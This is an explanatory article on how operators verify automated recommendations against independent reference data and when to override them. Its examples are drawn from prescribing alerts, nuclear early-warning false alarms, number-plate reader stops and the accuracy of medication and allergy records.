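# Verifying automated recommendations against reference data, and deciding when to override them

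## What it means to verify an automated recommendation

Decision-support systems are computer programs that identify something for a person or recommend what to do about it. Pilots, doctors, intelligence officers and caseworkers all use them. Usually a person, not the program, decides whether to act on the output and is responsible for verifying it first. Verifying the output means comparing it with records or observations from outside the program.

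A doctor might use electronic prescribing software to order clarithromycin, an antibiotic, for a patient who already takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting. The software warns that the combination can cause bleeding. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) built a simulated system of this kind for an experiment with Australian medical students, reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. After the user enters a prescription, an alert appears with a general warning followed by the details. The user then either removes the medicine or overrides the alert and gives a reason. The user can also open the medicine's entry in the Australian Medicines Handbook, a standard drug reference, directly from the alert.

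The alert is the recommendation, an output that a person may accept or reject. Here it is advice not to prescribe the antibiotic; elsewhere it might be a diagnosis or the identification of an aircraft. The doctor is the operator. The reference data include the handbook entry, the patient's medication list, and the patient's answer when the doctor asks whether he still takes warfarin. The last step is the doctor's decision to accept the recommendation, override it by acting against it, or hold, which means delaying the prescription until she has checked more, perhaps by phoning the pharmacy.

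A doctor who rereads an alert and finds it plausible has not verified it, because she has compared it only with her own expectations. Unaided judgement has a poor record against formulas. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a meta-analysis of 136 studies on the prediction of human health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. Forecasters cannot look up an outcome that has not happened yet, but the doctor has information she can look up. Her best chance of correcting the software is to check a source that it did not use or did not read properly.

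### Four outcomes, and one that the table leaves out

Advice can be right or wrong, and the operator can accept or reject it. In the prescribing case, accepting the alert means leaving out the antibiotic.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct acceptance: the patient avoids a dangerous combination | Rejection of right advice (algorithm aversion, in the broad sense): the patient gets the dangerous combination |
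| Advice is wrong | Commission error: the patient goes without a safe and useful medicine | Correct override: the patient gets the medicine |

A commission error is an action taken on wrong automated advice. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five experiments, Skitka includes two kinds: people follow a directive without verifying it against other available information, or they follow it despite information that contradicts it. Some later writers include only the second. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, for example, describes commission errors as cases in which clinicians follow incorrect AI advice while possessing contradictory clinical information. Anyone designing a check needs the wider definition, because the two kinds call for different remedies. Easier access to a handbook may help a doctor who never opens it, but it won't help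 one who reads the entry and still believes an incorrect alert.

Algorithm aversion, in the opposite corner of the table, originally had a narrower meaning. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey used the term for people who choose a worse human forecaster over a better algorithm. In their first study, participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw the true results. All participants then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus. Across five studies, people who had seen the model perform, including its errors, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had also seen it beat the human. Algorithm aversion in this sense is a preference between two forecasters over a series of cases. A doctor who dismisses one correct alert may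 have no such preference and may just have misread a date. Studies that count every rejection of right advice as algorithm aversion measure something broader, so their figures are not interchangeable with those of Dietvorst and colleagues.

The table classifies decisions by whether the advice was right and doesn't record whether anyone checked it. If 95 of every 100 alerts are right, a doctor who accepts them all without reading them makes 95 good decisions and never rejects right advice. A colleague who overrides every alert never makes a commission error. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal either habit, so an evaluation has to report separately how often operators accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

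Some failures fall outside the table because there is no advice to judge. Suppose the software has no rule for a dangerous pair of drugs, no alert appears, and the doctor prescribes both. She has made an omission error, which means she missed a problem because the system did not point it out. People also miss problems when they work without automation, so Skitka compared participants with and without an automated aid. Eighty undergraduates performed a simulated flying task in which they kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, reported waypoints on a map and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it gave no prompt on six of the 100 events. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for participants who had never had an aid. Both groups could see the gauges and map, and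 the experimenters had told the aided group that these instruments were always accurate.

Participants who used the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events on average, 88.67 against 83.68 for those without it. An aid can improve results even when its users show automation bias, which is one reason organisations can go a long time without noticing the bias.

Two borderline cases make studies hard to compare. When a scan-reading system labels an image "normal", the label is a recommendation, so a doctor who wrongly accepts it makes a commission error. If the system simply marks nothing and the doctor misses the tumour, that is an omission error, although the tumour goes undetected either way. The second case is overriding a correct alert, which Lyell and colleagues count as an omission error because the participant failed to detect a genuine prescribing error. The table above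 classifies the same act as rejecting right advice. Neither classification is wrong, but "omission rates" from different studies may measure different behaviour.

### Automation bias and complacency

The vocabulary comes largely from aviation research of the 1990s, when computers had taken over much of the navigation and fault detection on airliners. Kathleen Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center, and the psychologist Linda Skitka studied how this affected crews' decisions. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) defined automation bias as errors made when people rely on automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. The evidence came from pilots' own reports, flight simulations with pilots and experiments with students. *Automation Bias*, the same group's study of pilots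 in cockpits with electronic displays, used nearly the same words.

In those early definitions, the term refers to the errors. Later authors, including Lyell and colleagues, use it for the underlying tendency to use automated advice in place of one's own search for and weighing of information. The later usage is more practical because a doctor who has stopped opening the handbook shows the tendency every working day, including the many days when the alerts are right and no error results.

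Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Avoiding it does not always require checking everything. Looking up one alert in ten may be sensible for a drug that causes a mild rash but complacent for one that can kill. Before calling an operator complacent, an investigator must establish how much checking would have been appropriate, which cannot be determined from a bad outcome alone.

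Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, connected complacency and automation bias through attention. Complacency appears mainly when people have several things to do at once, so they attend to the tasks that need it and check the automated one too rarely. Automation bias appears when people make decisions with an imperfect aid. Here attention may also fail later, when the operator looks at the contradicting information but does not process it. Lyell and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing", and cite studies in which people followed wrong advice after viewing everything they needed to reject it. On this account, complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of how people direct their attention, and a log showing that the doctor opened the handbook page is weak evidence that she took in its contents.

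In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it. They used a third term, abuse, for designers and managers automating a function without regard for the effect on human performance. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of misuse and disuse. In their example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In their example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits of having them.

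Researchers now apply the same terms to AI. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, links automation bias to harms ranging from false legal accusations to death. The article on psychologists cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a large language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong.

### Why a person checks, and why reliability makes checking harder

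Although formulas often outperform people, people are kept in the process mainly because they can find out facts that the system lacks. The interaction software works from the medication list, and only the doctor can ask the patient whether that list is accurate. Systems that learn from data bring a further risk. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how a usually reliable cancer screening system, given a case unlike those in its training data, may wrongly predict low risk without any sign that the prediction is uncertain. Someone also has to answer for the decision, which is hard to do if they had no way to question the advice.

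Checking recommendations does not guarantee better results. Suppose a system gives 1,000 recommendations and 10 are wrong. An operator who accepts them all makes 10 errors. A second operator checks each one and catches eight of the 10, but also overrides 1% of the correct ones. She makes two commission errors and about 10 mistaken overrides, for a total of about 12 errors. Whether she did better depends on how serious each kind of error is. If a commission error kills someone and a mistaken override causes a day's delay, her checking was well worth it. If both are equally serious, the first operator did better. The more reliable the system, the more careful operators have to be not to reject correct recommendations.

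A more reliable system also gives its operator less reason to check it. Every lookup takes time, but it helps only when the recommendation is wrong. A lookup is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *d* the chance that the lookup reveals this, *L* the loss avoided and *c* the burden of the lookup. If a lookup takes a doctor 30 seconds and exposes four in five wrong alerts, she spends a little over six minutes for each error she catches when one alert in ten is wrong, and more than ten hours when one in 1,000 is. Ten hours may be worth spending to catch a potentially lethal error, but the patient gets the benefit, while the doctor has to find time for each lookup on busy days.

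A doctor also won't learn from her own experience that checking alerts is worth the effort. If one alert in 1,000 is wrong, about six doctors in ten would complete 500 lookups without finding an error, and they couldn't tell the system from a perfect one. A doctor who has stopped checking learns even less, because she seldom hears a complaint when a safe medicine is wrongly withheld. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists a record of general reliability, several concurrent tasks and the end of a shift among the conditions under which people are least likely to catch a system's errors.

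Skitka's results suggest that telling operators a system is fallible won't stop them from missing events it fails to announce. The participants knew that the aid was imperfect and thought it worse than it was. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, but they still missed unannounced events. A person can know that a system is imperfect, and even underestimate it, and still let it direct their attention, particularly when another task (here the joystick) needs them constantly.

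False alarms lead to the opposite habit, in which people ignore the software. Parasuraman and Riley name them as a common cause of disuse, and trace them to designers who ignore the base rate, or how often the condition occurs. Suppose 10 of 10,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and software flags all 10 but also flags 1% of the safe ones. It produces about 110 alerts, and only one in 11 is right, although the software classified 99% of the prescriptions correctly. Doctors who learn to click past these alerts do so because most of the ones they see are wrong. The same doctors may also take the absence of an alert as proof that a prescription is safe, since the software almost never misses a dangerous one.

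### The steps of a check

A sound check goes through five steps, and a failure at an early one spoils those that follow.

1. The operator, or whoever designs the procedure, chooses an independent source, which is one whose errors do not tend to occur together with the system's. If the handbook and the alerts draw on the same database, a mistake in that database appears in both, and their agreement proves little.
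2. She judges whether the reference data are current and complete. A stale record was right when someone made it but no longer matches the world, like a list that still shows warfarin a year after the patient stopped taking it. Incomplete data lack some true facts, such as the ibuprofen he buys without a prescription, so that finding no record of a drug is poor evidence that he does not take it.
3. She looks up the point on which the recommendation depends and takes in what she finds. The handbook can confirm that warfarin and clarithromycin interact. It cannot confirm that this patient takes warfarin.
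4. She decides whether to accept, override or hold. Her decision should reflect how far she trusts each source, what each kind of error would cost and how long the patient can wait.
5. The organisation shows afterwards that the check caught errors. For this it needs a record of what the operator consulted and decided, and some way to learn which recommendations were wrong, including those that everyone accepted.

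## Choosing a reference source that does not share the system's errors

To check a recommendation, a source must address the same question, be authoritative on it, be available in time, and be independent of the system. Few sources do well on all four criteria.

It is easy to misjudge whether an accurate source is relevant. In September 2025 a police sergeant in Colorado gave Chrisanna Elser a summons for stealing a $25 parcel from a porch. Townhall's *Falsely Accused Woman Is Suing After Flock Surveillance Misidentified Her* (2026) reports that he based his theory on roadside Flock Safety cameras, which had recorded her car in the area 20 times in the previous month. He also claimed to have video of the theft. Flock maintains that its system located the car accurately, but a record of a passing car cannot show who took the parcel. Her phone's location records and the video from her own car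 were better evidence because they placed her more than a quarter of a mile away. The police chief voided the summons after she sent in her evidence.

A source's authority also depends on the question. A drug handbook is an authority on drug interactions, but it doesn't list what a particular patient takes. The best source may take too long to consult. A doctor can often wait an hour for a pharmacist to call back, but officers who watch for nuclear missiles may have less than half an hour before impact.

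Independence is the hardest of the four for the operator to see. Suppose a clerk entered warfarin in the wrong patient's file, and both the prescribing software and the ward's medication screen read that file. By comparing the software's alert with the medication screen, a doctor could discover a fault that arose between the file and the alert, such as software that confused two drug names. The doctor could not discover the clerk's mistake this way, because both screens take the entry from the same file.

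### What a shared record does to the numbers

Suppose a system gives 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and an operator checks each one against a reference source that confirms 98% of the right recommendations and 10% of the wrong ones. If the source's errors are independent of the system's, it confirms 931 right recommendations and 5 wrong ones, so about 0.5% of the confirmed recommendations are wrong, compared with 5% before the check.

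Now suppose 30 of the 50 errors come from a record that the source also uses. The source confirms all 30, along with 2 of the remaining 20, so 32 of the 963 confirmed recommendations are wrong, or about 3.3%. The last column of the table extends the example to a source that shares all of the system's errors.

| | Independent source | Source shares 30 of the 50 errors | Source shares all 50 errors |
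|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice confirmed | 931 | 931 | 931 |
| Wrong advice confirmed | 5 | 32 | 50 |
| Share wrong after agreement | 0.5% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| Right advice disputed | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Wrong advice disputed | 45 | 18 | 0 |
| Share wrong after disagreement | 45 of 64 (70%) | 18 of 37 (49%) | 0 of 19 |

Shared errors also make a disagreement weaker evidence that the system is wrong. With the independent source, seven in ten disagreements occur because the system is wrong. With the partly shared source, about half do, and an operator who overrides at every disagreement will reject slightly more correct recommendations than incorrect ones. With the fully shared source, she would override only correct recommendations, so she would do better not to check.

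An operator who judges sources by how often they agree with the system will pick the wrong one. The independent source agrees with 936 of the 1,000 recommendations and the partly shared source agrees with 963, so the worse check looks more dependable. Finding out how often the system and the source are wrong together requires examining cases where the correct answer was later established by other means.

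Adding sources helps only if they are also independent of each other. If the operator consults a second source with the same rates, and its errors are independent of both the first source's and the system's, the two sources together confirm about 912 right recommendations and an average of 0.5 wrong ones. If the second source copies the first, consulting it adds work but the figures stay at 931 right and 5 wrong.

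### False alarms in nuclear early warning

The United States designed its missile warning system around independent observations, as Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Satellites detect the infrared radiation of a burning rocket motor, and several minutes later, for a long-range missile, ground radars track the missile itself. Different things cause false reports from the two kinds of sensor. Natural phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground can resemble a motor's infrared signature, but they give a radar no object to track. In October 1979 a radar falsely reported a launch after it picked up a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit, which had no burning motor for a satellite to detect.

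The route the data took mattered as much as how the sensors worked. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts, including the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which had bombers on alert, and the military command centre in the Pentagon. These posts also received data directly from the satellites and from Pave Paws, a radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles, while the other sensors sent data only to NORAD. A duty officer at SAC therefore had two separately computed displays for a submarine attack.

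On 9 November 1979 simulated attack data entered NORAD's computer by accident, and the displays showed a mass Soviet attack. UPI (2019) reports that alarms sounded at several defence sites. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that the warning did not look like a local glitch. The sites agreed because one computer supplied them all. *False Alarm*, a memorandum to the President, describes how the system automatically passed such warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The sensors' own data were the independent evidence. By the usual account, officers checked the satellites and radars within minutes and found that they had detected nothing. By then, according to Kimball (2019), bomber and missile forces had gone on full alert and the airborne emergency command post had taken off.

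The alarm of 3 June 1980 looked different. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later. SAC's staff phoned NORAD, which had no indication of a launch. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed missiles from submarines. Hart and Goldwater found that the staff at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the posts were receiving different indications. A faulty chip in the equipment that assembled NORAD's outgoing messages was putting the digit 2 at random into fields that should have held zeros.

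Phoning NORAD was a sound check that night in 1980 because the fault lay downstream of NORAD's analysis. In November 1979, NORAD would have told a caller that the attack was real, because the false data were already in its computer. Comparing the command posts with each other also exposed the error in 1980, but in 1979 it would have seemed to confirm the attack. The direct sensor data could reveal the error in both years because they bypassed the equipment that had failed.

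SAC had the direct data in June 1980, but its instructions required the duty officer to alert the bomber and tanker force at any indication of an attack and did not require him to check those data first. The crews had started their engines before the staff settled whether the attack was real. The fault recurred on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the crews went to their aircraft again. SAC then changed its instructions to require the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare the direct data with NORAD's. NORAD also installed a display that let its staff see what it was sending out, which they could not do before. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the incidents had not brought the country close to nuclear war, but they were less sure that the staff could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come just before it.

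In the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983, independent evidence came too late. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker outside Moscow that received data from the Soviet warning satellites. The system reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more. Soviet ground radars could check the report only several minutes later, when any missiles would have risen above the radars' horizon. Petrov reported a false alarm before then. He later said that he did not expect a war to begin with so few missiles and that he distrusted the satellite system because it was new. These were good reasons for doubt, but he had no second observation, and a real attack that began with five missiles would have looked the same to him. The radars then detected nothing. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflected from clouds, which would not cause a false detection on radar.

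### Number-plate readers and police stops

An automatic number-plate reader photographs passing vehicles, converts each plate to text and looks it up in a list of wanted plates. An alert can be false because the camera misread the plate or because the list is wrong, and each error needs a different check. San Francisco's police trained officers to make both checks before stopping a car. They were to look at the plate to confirm that it matched the alert, and then confirm with the database that the number had been reported as stolen or wanted.

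*Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (Judge Sessions, 2014), a federal appeals court decision, describes a case in which officers made only the second check. On a night in March 2009, a camera on a police car misread a 3 on Denise Green's plate as a 7. The photograph was too blurred to read. The officers in the camera car already had a suspect in custody, so they radioed the alert to colleagues and asked the dispatcher whether the number was wanted. The dispatcher correctly confirmed that it was, but no database search could have exposed the camera's error, because the officers were searching for the misread number.

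The officers had independent evidence. The dispatcher said that the wanted plate belonged to a grey GMC truck, and Green was driving a burgundy Lexus. The sergeant who stopped her knew this. He had also waited behind her at a red light with nothing blocking his view of the plate, and had matched only its first three characters. He called for help, and at least four officers took part in the stop. They pointed guns at Green and handcuffed her before the sergeant ran her full plate and found that nobody had reported her car stolen. The city's lawyers argued that the mismatch suggested the plate had been stolen and put on another car. That was possible, but the sergeant could have checked in seconds by reading the whole plate.

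The sergeant assumed the officers in the camera car had read the plate. They never said so, and no written policy made it their job. The trial court found his assumption reasonable and ruled for the city. The appeals court reversed that ruling and sent the case back, because a jury could find he should have checked for himself. It did not decide whether he or the city was liable.

In June 2026, a police officer in Plymouth, Minnesota, checked a Flock alert against a database that contained the same error as the list behind the alert. Plymouth Police Department's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the officer received an alert for a New Jersey plate, 34DTM, and searched for it in the National Crime Information Center (NCIC) database, which the FBI runs for police across the country. He found a report of a missing plate. He and his colleagues waited by the car, a Range Rover outside a department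 store, and boxed it in when the driver returned. The driver, Joel Feder, was a motoring journalist testing the car, and its plate was 3410DTM. The missing plate was 3403DTM, from another car in the manufacturer's fleet. The police record in California had left out the two middle digits, which New Jersey prints smaller on plates of this type.

Plymouth police later defended the search in a statement to FOX 9 (*Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*), saying that an officer who checked a plate by hand would have received the same information from NCIC. For that reason, the search could not verify the NCIC record. The cameras had raised alerts for the car on 26 June and 28 June, but the two alerts were no stronger evidence than one because both came from the same entry.

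In *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over 'Stolen' Plates*, Feder describes several other sources that could have exposed the mistake. The closest at hand was the plate itself. An officer showed him the camera's photograph, in which the small 10 was clearly legible, so the visual comparison that San Francisco required would have revealed two extra digits. An officer unfamiliar with New Jersey's format might still have taken them for decoration. Feder also says an officer told him that the cameras were tracking four other cars with the same pattern of plate in Minnesota that week. Five cars cannot all carry one missing plate, so the alerts together were evidence that the record was wrong. During the stop, the officers also checked the vehicle identification number, which is separate from the plates, and it came back clean. That made it less likely that the car was stolen but didn't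 show whether the plate was. The manufacturer's press fleet manager, who knew which plate had gone missing, settled the question by phone.

The record remained wrong after one town learned of the error. Weeks later, police stopped another motoring journalist, Tim Esterdahl, in a Range Rover with the plate 3408DTM. Jalopnik's *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops* reports that the officer tried the vehicle identification number but could not find it, because the manufacturer had never sold the car. The identification number records were independent of the faulty entry, but they contained nothing about this vehicle. The article also quotes Flock's communications chief, who argued that the software had worked correctly because it searched for the characters 34DTM and found them. It did not check whether the plate had any other characters.

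Better cameras would not have prevented either stop. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told Feder in The Drive's *Flock's CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop* that the software withholds an alert when any character is uncertain. That protects drivers like Green, whose plate a camera misread. It does not protect against a wrong entry in the list, because the software can read a plate correctly and still match it to that entry.

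San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo whose driver or passenger had pointed a gun at someone, but they did not have its plate number. In November 2025 they arrested two men after a Flock camera recorded a car of the same make and model five miles away. 10News' *Two men sue the City of San Diego over alleged wrongful arrest* reports the men's claim that a search of the camera records for their own plate would have shown them driving straight from an apartment complex to a cigar lounge. Video from the complex would have supported this. No court has ruled on the claim in that report, and the victim had identified one of the men. If the claim is right, the system that produced the lead also held evidence against it, which officers could have found with another search.

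### Questions for tracing a source

An officer beside a parked car can ask some of these questions on the spot, but few people can trace a database's suppliers during an emergency. Whoever designs the check should answer the remaining questions in advance and tell operators which sources count as independent.

- **Who first recorded this fact, and how did they know it?** In Plymouth the trail led back to a company that had lost one plate. If nobody can name the origin of a record, nobody can say whether two copies of it are independent.
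- **Do the system and the source have a supplier in common?** A different brand proves little. Feder points out in his interview with Langley that plate readers from Flock, Leonardo and Axon all search for plates listed in NCIC. Plymouth has since cancelled its contract with Flock, as Feder (2026), in *My City Canceled Flock's Contract*, reports, but another company's cameras would have received the same faulty entry.
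- **Where did the search term come from?** An operator who copies a number from the alert into a database has carried any misreading along with it. She should take the number from the object itself.
- **If the recommendation were wrong, what would this source show?** The answer depends on where the error arose. NORAD's staff could expose a fault in the outgoing messages but not false data in their own computer. If the source would show the same thing whether the advice was right or wrong, it cannot serve as the check.
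- **Did the second person know the system's answer before giving an opinion?** A colleague who has seen the alert, or a witness who sees only the suspect that the system picked out, may simply follow it.
- **Who can correct the record, and does the correction reach every copy?** According to Langley, a police department can suppress a Flock alert that it knows to be false, but only for itself. The faulty entry stays in NCIC until the agency that made it changes it, and until then a search in the next town will confirm it again.

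## Judging whether the reference data are current and complete

The number-plate record that misled the Plymouth police was wrong when someone entered it. Other records become wrong later, and some facts never reach the source. Even an independent source can have these problems, so an operator needs to know how old its information is and what it leaves out.

Besides being stale or incomplete, reference data can contain an error that someone has already corrected, but in a different system from the one the operator consults. Any of these three defects can make a check confirm wrong advice or contradict correct advice.

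| Defect | Confirming wrong advice | Contradicting right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Stale record | An alert warns that a patient takes warfarin. She stopped a year ago, but the pharmacy's list still shows it. | Software with up-to-date information allows an antibiotic. The doctor sees warfarin on an old list and withholds the antibiotic. |
| Missing record | Software finds no interaction. The medication list shows nothing that could cause one, because the patient buys his ibuprofen without a prescription. | An alert correctly warns that the patient takes warfarin. An outside clinic prescribed it, so the hospital's list lacks it and the doctor overrides the alert. |
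| Correction in another system | An alert warns of a penicillin allergy, and the allergy list agrees. A test has since shown no allergy, but the result is only in the test notes. | The hospital has removed the allergy, and its software recommends a penicillin. The family doctor's record still shows the allergy, so he refuses to prescribe it. |

A stale record supports advice that used to be right and counts against advice that has since become right. A missing record supports any advice that assumes there is nothing to find. If the correction to a stale record is in another system, the operator can make the same two mistakes, but she can fix them more easily by searching that system. Otherwise she needs new information, for example from asking the patient.

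### Medication and allergy lists

*Discrepancies in patients' medication lists from pharmacies in Sweden* (Hammar, Mzil and Eiermann, 2022) measured how often such lists are wrong. At 13 pharmacies, interviewers went through the printed list with each of 327 patients who had at least three prescriptions. Of the 2,567 prescriptions on the lists, 10.3% were no longer current, 9.3% duplicated another entry and 3.4% gave the wrong dose. Two thirds of the patients had at least one of these errors, and 32% took a prescription drug that was missing from the list. The interviewers checked the lists against the patients' own accounts, so some of the apparent errors may have been the patients' mistakes.

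The lists went wrong because doctors' systems sent new prescriptions to a national register, from which pharmacies printed the lists, but doctors could not look at the register. A dose change never reached the register unless the doctor issued a new prescription, and even then the old one stayed until the doctor removed it. Prescriptions also dropped off the list when they expired, usually after a year. This stopped outdated entries from piling up for decades, but it also removed drugs that patients were still supposed to take. In May 2021, Sweden replaced the register with a national list that doctors can see.

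*Assessing the Accuracy of Computerized Medication Histories* (2004), an older American study, found worse records among Department of Veterans Affairs patients who were at least 65 and had five or more prescriptions. Kaboli and colleagues interviewed 493 of these patients and found that the computer list fully matched what the patient took in only 5.3% of cases. The records lacked 25% of the drugs that patients were taking and 23.2% of their allergies, and patients no longer took 12.6% of the drugs listed as active. Better software does not necessarily solve the problem. *Evaluation of a Web-Based Medication Reconciliation Application Within a Primary Care Setting* reports a randomised trial of a tool for updating medication lists. Pharmacists worked out what each of 224 patients took, and found no discrepancies for 7.5% of the patients whose clinics had the tool and 7.6% of the others.

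*Potential Drug-Related Problems in Pediatric Patients*, a study of the decision-support system in Swedish pharmacies, identifies errors in the prescription list as one reason for irrelevant alerts but does not count the alerts affected. Hammar's figures allow a rough estimate. If one entry in ten is no longer current and alerts fall evenly across the entries, between one in ten and one in five alerts about a pair of listed drugs would concern a combination the patient does not take, depending on how often both drugs in a pair are out of date. The software also cannot warn about a drug that is missing from the list.

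Doctors often reject allergy alerts, and stale records are one reason. According to *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, hospital studies repeatedly find that prescribers override more than 90% of these alerts and consider most of the overrides appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, reports that a common reason is that the patient has tolerated the drug before, and that some prescribers said the allergy information in the record was inaccurate. A prescriber's opinion is weak evidence that an override was right, but testing shows that many penicillin allergy entries are wrong.

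*Reconciliation of health records following penicillin allergy testing of hospitalized patients* describes 146 inpatients tested for penicillin allergy, of whom 144 tested negative. Staff wrote an order to update the allergy status in 145 of the charts. However, the electronic record still listed 32 of the patients with negative tests as allergic, and staff reported the result to the family doctor in only 19 discharge summaries. An audit that counted only update orders would have missed these failures.

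Corrected records can also become wrong again. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows* reviews a 2026 study in which doctors removed the allergy entries of patients whom testing had cleared. Within a year, 15 of the 88 patients with complete follow-up had wrongly regained the entry, even though the hospitals shared an integrated record system. Asking the patient does not always catch the error. In another follow-up that the review cites, 23 of 351 people still considered themselves allergic six months after testing, though new reactions may explain some of these answers. Before deleting an allergy entry that conflicts with a negative test, a doctor should therefore check whether the patient has had a reaction since the test.

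*Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* explains that test results and notes about tolerated drugs, which could correct the allergy list, may be in sections of the same record that do not connect with it. A similar problem occurs between organisations when doctors stop prescriptions. *CancelRx Case Study* cites research in which pharmacies later dispensed 5% of the drugs that doctors had discontinued. *CancelRx implementation* explains that the CancelRx function sends the cancellation to the pharmacy electronically, by the same channel as a new prescription.

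A shared medication list reduces the number of places where a correction can get stuck, but the overall drop in discrepancies may overstate the benefit. *Implementation of a shared medication list in primary care* reports that patients had an average of 3.9 discrepancies before the shared list was introduced. The number fell afterwards, but much of the reduction was in less clinically important items, such as dietary supplements and medical devices.

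### How quickly records go out of date

Suppose a share *r* of the records in a source becomes untrue each year and nobody corrects them. After one year a share 1 − *r* is still true. If the same proportion of the remainder goes wrong in the second year, (1 − *r*)² are still true, and after *t* years the share is (1 − *r*)^*t*. With an assumed *r* of 3%, about 81% of the records are true after seven years and 74% after ten. Errors can survive that long even where lives depend on the data. The entry behind the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 had been wrong for at least a decade, writes Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*

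An organisation can also use the formula to decide how often to review its records. If it will accept up to 5% of its records being wrong, and 3% become wrong each year, it has to review each record about every 20 months. If 30% become wrong each year, the interval falls to about seven weeks.

The model applies a single rate, but most sources mix facts that change quickly with facts that hardly change. Suppose 90% of the records go wrong at 1% a year and the other 10% at 21%, which also averages 3% in the first year. After ten years, 82% of all the records are still correct, more than the simple model predicts, but only 9% of the fast-changing ones are. An operator who knows only the average for the source will trust the fast-changing records far too much.

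Hammar found that about 31% of the entries for anti-inflammatory drugs and 24% of those for urological drugs were no longer current, compared with one of the 126 entries for antithrombotic drugs, which include warfarin. These figures are shares at one moment, not yearly rates, but they suggest that an old warfarin entry is more trustworthy than an equally old one for an anti-inflammatory drug.

Changes also tend to happen together. A hospital stay may alter six prescriptions in a week, and the closure of a military base changes the use of every building on it. In the Swedish study, one patient in three had a list without errors. Fewer than one in five would have had one if each prescription had gone wrong independently and at the same rate. The errors were concentrated on fewer lists, and two thirds of the patients with any error had at least two. One wrong entry is therefore a reason to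 check the rest of the list. A hospital stay since the last observation also matters more than whether the list is six or nine months old.

To judge a record's age, the operator has to know which date she is reading. Suppose a man tells a nurse in 2021 that penicillin gave him a rash in 1984. The nurse adds the allergy to his record, and in 2026 a doctor opens the list and clicks "reviewed". The entry is then five years old and the review is new, but the operator should count from the rash, which was 42 years ago. A transfer to new software can also mislead her by giving every imported entry the date of the transfer. She should count from a review date only if the reviewer observed something new, for example by testing the man for the allergy.

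Current reference data can be wrong for a question about the past. Someone deciding whether a dismissal in 2015 was lawful needs the law as it stood in 2015. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested language models on questions about statutes. On questions about the law before an amendment, models with web search did substantially better on recent questions than on older ones, probably because web searches favour current texts. The paper recommends collections that keep every version of a statute and can be filtered by the relevant date.

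### When finding no record means something

A search that finds nothing is good evidence only if the source would have contained the fact had it been true. Let *p* be the chance, before the search, that the fact is true, and let *c* be the share of such facts that the source contains. If the search finds nothing, and would have found any record that was there, the chance that the fact is true is

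*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose one patient in ten takes a drug that would make a new prescription dangerous. If the medication list contains 99% of the drugs that patients take, finding no entry for the drug reduces the chance that the patient takes it from 10% to about 0.1%. If the list contains 75%, as the veterans' records did overall, the chance falls to 2.7%, which may still be too high when the combination is dangerous. If the list never includes drugs of that kind, the chance stays at 10%. The Swedish list never included drugs sold without a prescription, although 55% of the patients said they took some.

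The operator usually cannot estimate *c* from the screen, so the organisation has to measure it by sampling facts it knows from elsewhere and counting how many the source contains. It should report *c* separately for each kind of fact, since a list can be nearly complete for prescriptions and empty for everything else.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) shows how much an incomplete record can reduce language models' use of other evidence when they check answers. The experiment used internet standards, which newer documents often replace. Four models received an answer that cited a replaced document, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of the old document and its replacement. Some runs also included a line from a record of replacements. When that record was correct, the models caught all or nearly all of the 48 outdated citations.

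The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 replaced documents as in force. The models did worse with this record than with no record.

| Outdated citations caught, of 24 | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
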